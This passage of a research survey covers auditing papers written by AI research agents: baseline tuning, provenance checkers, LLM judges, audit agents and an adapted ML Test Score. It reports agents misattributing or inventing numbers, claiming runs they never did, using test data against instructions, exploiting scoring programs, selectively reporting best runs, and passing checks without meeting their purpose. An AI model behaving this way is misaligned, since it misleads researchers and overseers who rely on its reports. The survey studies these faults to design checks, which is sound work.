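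The researchers also checked how far tuning alone could improve the baselines. On six benchmarks, they gave the agent Claude Opus 4.6 the usual time and hardware but let it change only existing settings. The table compares these gains with the average of four unrestricted runs.

| Benchmark | Gain from tuning only | Unrestricted gain |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| DART-Eval | 2.7% | 6.1% |
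| TIDMAD | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| CheMixHub | 1.4% | 11.6% |
| Mars-Bench | 4.3% | 45.9% |
| PFDelta | 4.6% | 47.9% |

Tuning alone accounts for nearly half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, the only two of the six benchmarks whose original papers ran the baseline with fixed settings. Six benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, but this is the result to expect if untuned baselines are easy for a new method to improve on.

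The agents' methods sometimes used far more computing power than the baseline. On CarbonGlobe, Opus combined 14 models that took about 49 GPU-hours to train, while one run of the baseline took 4.5. In a later experiment, extra instructions, including one not to tune the baseline or combine several copies of it, raised Opus's average gain from 10.4% to 20.1%. That restriction makes sense if the goal is a higher score, but a paper claiming a better method would also have to report how well the baseline performs with 49 GPU-hours.

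Agents may not tune well unless someone tells them to. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that AIDE, an agent that builds machine learning models, scored higher in seven of nine competitions when given advice on tuning. If an agent tunes both its own method and the baseline poorly, the comparison depends partly on which has the better default settings.

Some claims about agents themselves rest on weak baselines. In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, often with thousands of lines of software to guide the search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared one such system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine maths problems, at a cost of $20 per problem. The first method, which asks a model for many separate programs and keeps the best one, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve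 on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change.

All the methods in that comparison received the same plain prompt. ShinkaEvolve's own prompt for one of the problems includes expert hints and the best known result. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in three of three runs with that prompt and in one of three with the plain prompt. A rival given only the plain prompt could therefore look worse just because of the prompt.

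### Limits of the check

A published number may be wrong or may depend on details the paper leaves out. Ding and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models. It fully reproduced none of the studies whose code would run. On CarbonGlobe, the published error is probably slightly too low because the original researchers used the test set to choose their model, so a careful reproduction should not match it.

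A reproduced baseline can match the published score despite errors. If it uses the official code, it will repeat any mistake in the official evaluation script. Two errors in the reproduction could also cancel out. And if an agent keeps adjusting the baseline until its test score equals the published one, the match is not evidence that the setup is correct.

A baseline can match its published number and still be weak. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) audits methods that try to find the step where an agent's run went wrong. The official code for one published method reproduced its reported accuracy, scoring 0.151, but a rule that always picks the first step scored 0.159. Of 30 comparisons with simple position-based rules, only six showed a reliable advantage for the more complex method.

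Equal tuning is also hard to define. Two methods can have the same number of trials, but one may have three settings to tune and the other ten. They can also cost the same but take different amounts of time. On the same $20 budget, Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods took 1 to 3 hours per problem, and ShinkaEvolve took about 10.

A sound tuning procedure can also give a misleading result if something else is wrong. The team that developed the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models with fewer than 500 million weights.

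Careful researchers can still get conflicting results. In another 2025 comparison, Semenov and colleagues found that the optimizer Mars beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Their batches had at least 400,000 tokens, while those in Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments had at most 100,000. Each group chose batches that suited its hardware, so each ranking may be correct under its own conditions.

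### A rule for tolerance, tuning and failure

The researcher should first run the baseline with its published settings and decide in advance how close its score must be. If she runs it k times, the published score is an average of m runs, and both have the same spread, a reasonable tolerance is

t × s × √(1/k + 1/m)

As in the previous section, s and t come from her own k runs. With five runs and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the tolerance is about 1.5 points if the published score is from a single run and 0.9 if it is an average of five. A baseline that scores too high should also fail, because test answers may have leaked into its training data or the test may be easier than the published one.

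A tolerance of 1.5 points could hide the whole of a 1-point gain. She should therefore compare her method with the higher of the two baseline scores:

cautious gain = new score − max(reproduced baseline, published baseline)

In the opening example, this gives 81 − 80 = 1 even before she finds the fault. On GTPBD it gives 73.68 − 69.87 = 3.81. If she thinks the published score is unfairly high, as on CarbonGlobe, she can explain why and report both gains.

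Next, she should tune both methods with the same number of trials and the same computing power per trial, choosing settings only by their validation scores. The count should include every version of her method she tried during development. If a research agent tests 60 versions of its own idea, the baseline should also get 60 trials, and the agent's logs make the number easy to verify. When the best value of a setting is at the edge of the range she tried, she should widen the range. If tuning lifts the baseline above its published score, she should compare her method against the new score.

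If the baseline score still falls outside the tolerance, the researcher should report the published and reproduced scores, list the known differences in set-up and describe what she tried. She can then claim an improvement over "our implementation" of the old method, but not over the method itself.

An agent needs firmer rules. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Into the Unknown* that agents writing research papers often checked their own work leniently and reduced the scope of their task. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce published claims, and compares their results with a target number fixed beforehand. The separate checking program suggested earlier could do the same for baselines if it stored the published score and the tolerance before the first run.

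## Audits of papers written by AI research agents

Reproducing the baseline removes one common source of error from an agent's paper. Several groups have looked for other errors by comparing agents' papers with their code, logs and result files.

### Four chances to go wrong

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that can run a study and write it up, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system chances to commit four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, using test data in training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after the fact. They invented a new task so that no model could already have seen the answers. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a classifier must learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red".

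To check for leakage, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 20% flipped, even someone who knew the rule would score only about 80%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test labels. Neither system scored that high.

To test how the systems chose benchmarks, the researchers offered them 20 versions of the task under random names, each listed with its best previous score. The systems tended to pick the first few on the list or versions with high previous scores, which were the easy ones. Their choice of metric was also arbitrary and could depend on the order of the options in the instructions, but the researchers found no sign that the systems picked metrics that made their results look better.

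Both systems did choose which experiments to report after running them, using an internal score that took test results into account. The score therefore favored experiments that did well on the test set even when their training or validation results were weak. Both systems also sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or generated their own, without mentioning it in the paper.

Luo and colleagues then used a language model to judge whether runs contained such faults. The model was 51% accurate, close to guessing, when given only the paper, and 74% accurate when also given the logs and code. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise warns against relying on an automatic reviewer alone.

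*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 201 open-ended research tasks from machine learning workshops. Coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the cases the researchers inspected. The agents used models available in 2025, so this figure is a poor guide to current agents.

### 135 papers on open problems

The benchmark by Lee and colleagues includes much newer models. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and listed what a successful version of each would have to contain. Nine agents attempted all 15 studies, with no time limit and with access to the original papers, code and data. GPT-6-Astra graded every submission four times, partly by comparing each agent's paper with its code and logs.

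Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed this integrity audit, and none met all of the scientists' conditions. GPT-6-Astra, the same model as the judge, passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5, for example, passed on none. Models released since the audit may therefore pass more often.

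An AI agent can find a good method and still describe it wrongly in its paper. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models planned experiments on eight research problems, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert with less than half the computing power. The test measures how well the final method works, so this result doesn't show whether the model would describe that method accurately.

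*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed all 540 gradings criterion by criterion to find out why submissions failed the integrity audit. They most often failed the criteria that compare the paper with the work. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the described method matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers traced back to recorded results, but only 1% of the checks for results typed directly into the code.

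Many of the mismatches were small. One paper claimed 400 training epochs, but the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds, but the agent had run nine. Lee and colleagues traced one set of missing experiments to the agent's checking program. Claude Fable 5 had left four planned runs out of its schedule and then built the program from that schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

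### Real numbers in the wrong place

Provenance is the record of which run, data and code produced a given number. Suppose a paper on click prediction reports an area under the curve of 0.797 as the average of five runs, but 0.797 was the result of the best single run and the average was 0.793. The paper's claim is false even though 0.797 appears in the logs.

To find out how common this is, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand.

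| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files contain this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| The value occurs only for another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| The value has no source in the files | 6 |
| Not a result, for example a chosen setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were somewhere in the agent's files. The share is 81% after adjusting for how the researchers drew the sample. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's score. Others reported a standard deviation as an average error, or a single seed's result as the mean of three.

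The researchers' conclusion that misattribution is a major failure in this benchmark, and that numbers without any source are the minority, is less certain than it looks, because an agent's files can contain so many numbers that an invented one would match something by chance. When the researchers shifted the reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, about 88% of the shifted values occurred somewhere in the files. At that rate, if the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, about 47 would have had a match. Ignoring large data dumps lowers the expected number of matches to about 38.

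The baseline's 0.9992 is unlikely to be a coincidental match, because it measures the same quantity in a closely related run. But another paper reported an overhead of 1.57, and the only match was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The agent may have invented the overhead figure, or computed it without saving the result. The labels establish that many numbers lack proper support, but they are weaker evidence about how those numbers got into the papers.

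### Tracing a number to its run

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. This accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in the two labelled samples. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around the number with the words around each match:

1. It extracts the numbers from the paper, except for whole numbers and those with only one significant digit. It also collects the surrounding words or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
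2. It searches the result files for values that round to the same number, ignoring large data dumps, the paper's own text and the code.
3. It scores how well the words around each match fit the words around the claim.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, made by changing the last decimal place by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 in either direction.
5. It certifies the claim if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

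The score is

s = shared words / √(words in either context × words in the claim's context)

If the claim has ten relevant words, the entry in the file has six, and they share four, they contain 12 different words in total and the score is 4 / √(12 × 10) ≈ 0.37. In a real example, one paper reported that "half-chain entropy" rose to 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, and certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program didn't certify the result.

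Of the 85 claims the program certified, 78 (92%) were correct according to the human labels. The word score does most to prevent misattribution. The decoys guard against chance matches, and adding them reduced the share of deliberately wrong values that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The program certifies only about 23% of numerical claims. In the two samples, 57% and 72% of the uncertified claims were traceable. An uncertified number therefore needs a closer look, but it is more likely to be right than wrong.

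Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human annotators. The table compares the methods on 129 labelled claims not used for tuning, 94 of them traceable.

| Method | Claims accepted | Accepted claims that were traceable | Share of traceable claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Provenance checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
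| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and Opus both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

On these claims, Opus was as precise as the checker and found far more of the traceable numbers, but it relied on the checker to find the candidate matches. Across all the labelled claims, Opus accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. The checker also gives the same answer every time and shows the entry behind each decision. It makes sense to use both and have a person read the claims on which they disagree.

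The checker's results are less suitable for ranking agents. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable claims both for GPT-5.6-Sol and for the other agents. But the researchers had filled about 40% of that sample with claims the checker had already certified, which would tend to make the agents look similar.

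In the full papers, the checker finds only about a third of traceable claims on average. If it found the same share for every agent, it could not certify much more than a third of any agent's numbers. It must therefore work much better on GPT-6-Astra's files, perhaps because their labels are clearer. Some low-scoring agents may have written accurate papers but left files that are hard to search.

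An agent can avoid most misattribution by having a program insert each value from the result file instead of typing it. The program can still select the wrong entry, but anyone can see which one it used.

### Judges that disagree

Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the official instructions and criteria, to test whether the integrity audit's results depend on the judge. Opus passed 12 of them, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The two judges gave the same verdict on 22 submissions, and Opus was more lenient on seven of the other eight.

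Each judge was much more consistent with itself than with the other judges. GPT-6-Astra's four gradings all agreed on 90% of the criteria, so repeating an audit with the same model gives little indication of whether another model would agree.

The pass rate is sensitive to small differences in the judge's leniency, partly because a paper has to meet every integrity criterion, and there are about 18 on average. If a paper had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would pass the audit 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15% of the time. With a 95% chance, it would pass about 40% of the time.

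Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models third. Relative to GPT-6-Astra, Opus was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference in leniency between companies was not statistically significant. The two judges ran in different software, which may explain some of the disagreement. Nobody has compared their conflicting verdicts with a human expert's, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate.

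Counts of individual faults also depend on the auditor. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to flag possible integrity violations in an agent's log and another to check them and look for more. It found 3,964 violations in 300 runs by six agents, about 13 per run, and only one run had none. Misreported work and exaggerated contributions made up 57.6% of the violations.

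The researchers tested their method on 60 other runs that 17 AI researchers had annotated. About 87% of its findings matched an annotation, and it found 83% of the annotated violations. With a different model as the second auditor, 96% of the findings matched, but the method found only 54% of the violations. If these rates applied to the 300 runs, the method with the different auditor would have reported about 2,350 violations instead of 3,964. The six agents included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5-mini but not the strongest models that Lee and colleagues tested, so the count may not apply to those models.

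### Audit agents

A language model can check the work behind a paper as well as grade the finished paper. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its code, data and reasoning after every step. A separate audit agent can search these records, answer a scientist's questions about them and rerun an analysis.

To test this, the researchers took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. The audit agent detected the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when it had the records and 0.268 when it did not. Flagging every claim would have given an F1 of 0.67.

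Organized records also helped. Audits scored lower on two other research systems, whose notebooks and logs were less orderly. In one system's report, the researchers changed the share of data available for a colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits noticed, because the data summary pointed to another file for the true value. All three audits of another altered claim missed the removal of a warning about using the validation data twice.

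In a second experiment, eight people had an hour each to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had the audit agent and the full research records. The people with the agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors, against 0.25 for the others. The headline figure of 14 times as many valid errors is the ratio of these averages. The group without the agent found only one planted error, and a second would have halved the ratio. The experiment also can't show how much of the difference came from the agent and how much from the extra records.

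All the planted errors were in the report, so the correct information was still in the code or records. An audit agent may do less well when the records themselves are wrong. The audit agent also helped find a real fault of a different kind in an earlier run of DiscoveryAgent on protein data, which had used saved predictions from an unknown source. It traced them to the round in which the research agent had downloaded the test data, despite being told not to. The researchers blocked the download and resumed the run from the previous round.

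### Selected results

Provenance checks can also pass a misleading result if every number in it is real. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents try to invent a machine learning method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. The human method trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

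Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarize how some of these agents overstated their results. The agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their logs show they were aware of it. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Choosing a different run for each dataset exaggerates the result more than choosing one run for all of them. Suppose an agent trains 20 equally good models and tests them on five datasets, where scores vary by chance as much as in the earlier example of picking the best of 20 seeds. Picking the best score on each dataset then raises the average by the same amount as there, about 0.93 points. If the agent instead picks the single model with the best average, the noise partly cancels across the datasets, and the gain is only

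0.93 / √5 ≈ 0.42 points

Tracing each score would confirm that it came from a real run. The checking program would also need a complete list of runs, including those the paper leaves out, to detect selective reporting.

Agents can also select among different analyses. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their assigned beliefs. 86% of the reports passed an AI review of their methods, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. Because each analysis may be defensible on its own, the paper proposes having agents run and record many plausible analyses to show how much the answer depends on the choice of analysis.

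### Which checks could catch these faults

The table matches the main faults to checks from earlier sections. The counts come from the 135 submissions that Lee and colleagues tested, and one paper can have several faults.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Check that could catch it | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of test data in development | 23 papers | Keep the test labels out of reach and log which files the code opens | Data |
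| Data cut or replaced without mention | Both systems tested by Luo and colleagues | Compare the row count and values with the official dataset | Data |
| A described part of the model never runs | An example from Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Switch it off and see whether the output changes | Training |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 papers | Rerun the baseline and compare the published score | Baseline |
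| Paper and code don't match | 90 papers | Compare the stated settings with those saved by the run | Provenance |
| Numbers contradict the records | 85 papers | Trace each number to its run | Provenance |
| Claims of work that the agent never did | 68 papers | Compare each claim with a list of completed runs | Provenance |
| Only the best of many runs reported | InnovationEval | Count every run and repeat the best one with new seeds | Provenance |

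Detecting most of the common faults requires checking the provenance of reported results, which production test suites largely assume is correct. A production pipeline can pass a model's score directly to the program that decides whether to release the model, so nobody has to copy the score into a sentence. The ML Test Score requires teams to store model specifications and make training reproducible, but none of its 28 tests checks which run produced a reported number.

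Few of these faults would show up in a training check. Silent training errors could still be common in agents' research, since the audits mainly compare a paper with the agent's own records and can miss errors that affect both. For example, if the optimizer never updates the last layer, the log and the paper will contain the same poor score, and an auditor will find no contradiction.

Data checks may matter more than the 23 papers suggest. Luo and colleagues didn't catch either of their systems looking at test labels, but Siow and colleagues found that agents exploited test files or the scoring program in 88% of runs on one set of machine learning competitions. Siow's team had deliberately left the test files within reach and told the agents not to use them for development. Putting the files out of the agents' reach would be a more reliable safeguard than the instruction.

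These checks can't catch every failure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on agents that spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and kept working on ideas that had failed. According to R&D World, they also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their several AI review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

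## Scoring one research experiment with the ML Test Score

Suppose an agent invents a new loss function for classifying images. It trains the same network with the standard loss and with its own on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. With three seeds each, accuracy averages 77.0% with the standard loss and 78.2% with the new one, so the agent writes a paper reporting a gain of 1.2 points. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, gains above about 0.8 points are statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain this one. However, the agent tried 40 versions of its own loss on validation images and left the baseline at its default settings.

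Agents often mistake a result for an improvement. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined existing logs of agents at work. In runs where agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, only 16% of the results they read as improvements beat the run's best so far. On a set of chip design tasks, the figure was 29%. Later experiments built on 91% of the supposed improvements in the language model runs and 52% of those in the chip design tasks.

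### Sorting the 28 tests

The table applies each test in the ML Test Score to the invented experiment. "Same" means that a test carries over nearly unchanged, and "new" means that it needs a substitute. These labels are this report's own analysis, since Breck and colleagues wrote the tests for live services. The last column shows whether the test was run by the agent or by a separate checking program that the agent can't edit.

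| Test | Sorting | What it requires here | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data 1: schema | Same | Image size, pixel range and images per class match the dataset's documentation | Checker |
| Data 2: useful features | New | Removing any part of the new loss lowers accuracy | Agent |
| Data 3: feature cost | None | Concerns the upkeep of a live feature | – |
| Data 4: project rules | New | The experiment obeys the benchmark's rules, such as no extra training images and no choices based on test labels | Checker |
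| Data 5: privacy | None | The images are public | – |
| Data 6: adding features quickly | None | Concerns a team's speed | – |
| Data 7: feature code | Same | The code that crops and rescales images has tests | Agent |
| Model 1: review | Same | Someone other than the agent reviews the code, and a repository stores it | Nobody |
| Model 2: offline and live results | New | The gain on validation images recurs on the test images and on a second dataset | Agent |
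| Model 3: tuning | Same | Both losses get the same number of tuning trials | Nobody |
| Model 4: effect of model age | None | No model stays in service | – |
| Model 5: simpler model | Same | A small, well-known change to the standard loss does no better | Agent |
| Model 6: subsets | Same | Accuracy doesn't fall sharply for any class | Agent |
| Model 7: groups of people | None | The claim isn't about people | – |
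| Infrastructure 1: reproducible training | Same | Two runs with one seed give the same weights | Checker |
| Infrastructure 2: model code | Same | The new loss is correct on a few inputs worked out by hand | Agent |
| Infrastructure 3: whole pipeline | Same | One command goes from the raw images to the paper's table | Agent |
| Infrastructure 4: approval before serving | New | Approval before reporting: a program outside the agent's control scores the saved models first | Checker |
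| Infrastructure 5: debugging | Same | The agent can follow one image through the calculation | Agent |
| Infrastructure 6: canary | None | There are no users | – |
| Infrastructure 7: return to an older model | None | There is no live model to replace | – |
| Monitoring 1: changes in other systems | New | Both methods run with the same recorded versions of the libraries and data | Checker |
| Monitoring 2: inputs match the schema | Same | The test images match it as well as the training images | Checker |
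| Monitoring 3: training/serving skew | New | With random changes off, a raw image gives identical inputs in training and evaluation, and for both methods | Checker |
| Monitoring 4: age of the live model | None | There is no live model | – |
| Monitoring 5: invalid numbers | Same | None appear in the loss, gradients or weights | Checker |
| Monitoring 6: speed and memory | New | Both methods get the same computing time | Agent |
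| Monitoring 7: live quality | New | The gain exceeds the noise floor in new runs with fresh seeds | Agent |

The first version of this sorting had 12 tests that carry over, 7 that need a substitute and 9 that don't apply. The example moved the speed and memory test from the third group to the second, because speed can affect a research comparison as well as a live service. If a new loss makes each training step 30% slower and both methods train for the same number of epochs, the method with the new loss gets 30% more computing time. The final counts are 12, 8 and 8. They would change with the subject, since a study of patient records needs the privacy test and a face classifier needs the test for groups of people.

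The schema test also applies to a research experiment, but it is weak for images. If the loading code turned every photograph upside down, the size, pixel range and class counts would all still match the schema.

Some research systems already use versions of these substitutes. In *AIRA_2* (2026), a separate program computes the scores, so agents never report their own. It picks the final model using a tenth of the training data, which neither the agents nor the search has used. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a system that measures training time outside the code its agents can edit, and rejects a faster program if its accuracy is too low. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) uses a simple form of the last test in the table. Its agent keeps a change only if the score improves by more than 0.0005,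 a margin based on repeated identical runs. Before each run, the agent must also write down what result would disprove its idea.

### What the original score makes of it

Under the original rule, each test that carries over and that someone ran earns only half a point, because no system repeats it regularly. The substitutes earn nothing because they are different tests. The experiment therefore gets 1.0 for data, 1.0 for the model, 2.0 for infrastructure and 1.0 for monitoring:

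score = min(1.0, 1.0, 2.0, 1.0) = 1.0

In Google's bands, this score means some testing with possibly serious gaps. But a flawless experiment would also score 1.0, because only two data tests and two monitoring tests carry over, each worth half a point. The agent could tune the baseline and find an outside reviewer without changing the score. Accepting the substitutes raises this experiment only to 1.5 and the flawless one to 2.0.

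The credit for repetition causes the opposite problem. If the agent scheduled its existing tests to run every night on unchanged files, its score would double to 2.0, although nobody would learn anything new. Repeating tests is useful while the code is changing, but for the finished paper it matters more that the tests ran on the exact version that produced the result.

The rule also gives points for running a test, whether or not it passes, on the assumption that the team will fix any failures. An agent that has already finished its paper could record the failure, get the half point and leave the claim unchanged.

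### An adjusted rule

A rule for single experiments could work like this:

1. Before the experiment starts, someone other than the agent decides which tests apply and gives a reason for each omission.
2. A test that passes earns half a point if the agent ran it and saved the output. It earns a full point if a program or person outside the agent's control ran it on the code and data behind the reported result.
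3. Each group's score is its points divided by the number of tests that apply, and the final score is the lowest of the four.
4. Five tests are compulsory because a fault in any of them could produce the whole gain: benchmark rules, equal tuning, approval before reporting, equal preprocessing and fresh seeds. If one of them fails or nobody runs it, the paper can't claim the gain.

The example now scores 3 out of 4 for data, 1.5 out of 5 for the model, 3.5 out of 5 for infrastructure and 5 out of 6 for monitoring:

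score = min(75%, 30%, 70%, 83%) = 30%

It also fails a compulsory test, because nobody tuned the baseline. Suppose the checking program gives the standard loss 40 trials as well, and the baseline's accuracy rises to 77.9%. The gain shrinks to 0.3 points, below the 0.8 needed for significance.

The fourth rule resembles a distinction in *Spark-to-Paper* (2026), a paper-writing system that stops work for some violations and only gives a warning for others. The first rule has a stricter precedent in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of how language models write code. The agent running that study could not start the main experiment until a program had checked the written plan and at least 24 hours had passed since a researcher signed it through a separate channel. The agent stopped again after the signature because one setting didn't match the plan. A trial run proposed earlier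 would have produced artificial data matching the expected result, which the analysis script would have read as real.

The adjusted rule has its own weaknesses. Whoever decides which tests apply can change the score considerably. For example, excluding the reviewer and tuning tests would raise the model group's score from 30% to 50%. The half and full points are arbitrary, and a single test counts for more in a small group than in a large one. There is also no evidence that results with higher scores are more likely to hold up. Finding out would require scoring many papers and then trying to replicate them.

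A more serious weakness is that an agent can pass a test without achieving the test's purpose. It could give the baseline its 40 trials but choose learning rates that are all far too high. It could ask a second copy of itself for the code review, or write tests for the cropping code that can never fail. A program that only counts trials, reviews and tests would accept all of this.

### OmniScientist's checks

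*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that enforces many such conditions while its agents work. The system develops an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. To finish either of the first two stages, the agent submits a structured record, and a Python function accepts it or returns a reason for rejection. After a rejection, the agent keeps working until its record passes or it runs out of steps.

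The idea check requires:

- a research question, a hypothesis, a plan and a result that would refute the hypothesis
- at least five candidate ideas and three literature searches
- a study that needs no physical experiment
- the smallest claim worth publishing, the evidence for and against its novelty, and what the data can't establish
- an estimate of how many decisive events the data contain
- a statement on whether any step uses the true labels when making a decision
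- an account of any raw items the agent inspected
- no phrases such as "first" or "no prior work"

The table lists the conditions for finishing the experiment, with the number of rejections in 36 runs on different datasets.

| Condition | Rejections |
|---|---|
| The record gives a verdict, which may be negative | 21 |
| At least one program ran successfully | 0 |
| The agent looked at the raw data before giving a positive verdict, if the task allowed it | 1 |
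| The record lists the decisive numbers | 3 |
| Every reported number appears in a program's output | 1 |
| A program loaded the real data | 0 |
| At least 60% of reported numbers appear in the combined outputs | 0 |
| The correction for multiple tests covers every test, including those left out of the paper | 1 |
| The record considers whether the predictor and the outcome come from the same source | 0 |
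| There are at least four analyses, each with a figure | 0 |
| The headline result comes first and is one of the analyses kept in the paper | 9 |
| The headline result is significant, unless the verdict is that there is no clear effect | 0 |
| Other non-significant analyses stay out of the paper | 51 |

A final check of the manuscript compares every number with the experiment's record, reverts any polishing edit that changes a number or claim, deletes statements on a list of exaggerations, and makes sure the document compiles.

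The first two checks rejected 115 submissions, 28 at the idea stage and 87 at the experiment stage. Only four of the 36 runs passed both without a rejection. By Li and colleagues' own counts, 60 of the 115 rejections, or 52%, were for how agents selected their results. They report two-thirds, which is about right for the experiment stage alone. Another 49 rejections were for information the agent had left out, mostly blank fields. A program can easily detect a blank field but can't verify what the agent later writes in it.

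On its own, the 60% rule would allow a record with 50 numbers to include 20 that no program had produced. OmniScientist also requires every number to appear in the output, so the 60% rule should never make a difference. But even the stricter condition tests only whether a value occurs somewhere. A run executed about 32 programs on average, so a wrong number could match a value in many different outputs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching for the value alone accepts most unsupported numbers. The single rejection for a missing number is therefore weak evidence for *OmniScientist*'s conclusion that outright fabrication is rare.

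The most frequently used condition also hides information. OmniScientist removed 67 of 332 analyses (20%) from its papers, and its instructions allow it to leave out even a failed test of the original hypothesis. The correction for multiple tests still counts these analyses, which makes the remaining p-values fairer, but readers don't learn which ideas failed. The system also wrote a paper for one run that never passed the experiment check.

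### Other coded checks

OmniScientist's rejections show how often its checks intervened, but not how many faults they missed. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 16 saved research projects, seven with known defects. Its program traces reported numbers to logs and searches the code for suspicious patterns, such as keeping a model because it has the best test accuracy so far. It blocked five of the seven defective projects and two of the nine sound ones. One of the five was blocked by luck, because the program would still have blocked it after someone corrected the error.

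It missed a script that divided the errors for one segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset. If a segment has a quarter of the data, this mistake halves its root-mean-square error:

√(sum of squared errors / 4n) = ½ × √(sum of squared errors / n)

The log contains the wrong value, so the number in the paper matches the log. A language model that read the code and logs found this fault and the other six, and approved all nine sound projects. The researchers had already seen these projects when they finished the coded checks, so the program may do worse on others. VeriLoop also keeps a list of claims, and each claim must pass seven checks. Four of these checks rely on what the agent declares, for example that it didn't use test data to choose a model.

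Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, replace the search for a matching value with a recalculation. For every number in the paper, the agent writes a few lines of code that compute it from the raw data. The number passes if

|recalculated value − printed value| ≤ ½ × 10^(−decimals)

For a reported accuracy of 78.2%, the code must produce a result between 78.15 and 78.25. The code can't contain the printed number or read files that the agent created or changed during the session. On 300 numbers that agents had added or changed in papers, this method caught 12 of 13 errors, while a search for stored values caught one. Both methods flagged a similar number of correct values as errors.

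Running the check automatically also made a difference. The researchers planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had an agent revise each paper. Without the check, about three errors per paper remained, and offering it as an optional tool barely changed that. When it ran after every edit, none remained. These errors suited the method because correct code already existed for each number. The method doesn't test whether the code computes what the sentence describes. In one paper, an agent's code counted 14 data series when only 12 were distinct, and the number passed. In the invented experiment, code that averaged the best three of five seeds would also pass.

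### What the 28 tests leave out

A version of the rubric for research would need several tests that the original lacks, most obviously a test of provenance, which PaperAnchor partly covers.

Another is a complete list of runs, including failures. Suppose the new loss was trained four times, and one run collapsed to 1% accuracy, the accuracy of random guessing among 100 classes. The average accuracy is 58.9% with that run and 78.2% without it. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) includes an evaluation plan that forbids agents to drop failed seeds and fixes in advance how failures count towards the score.

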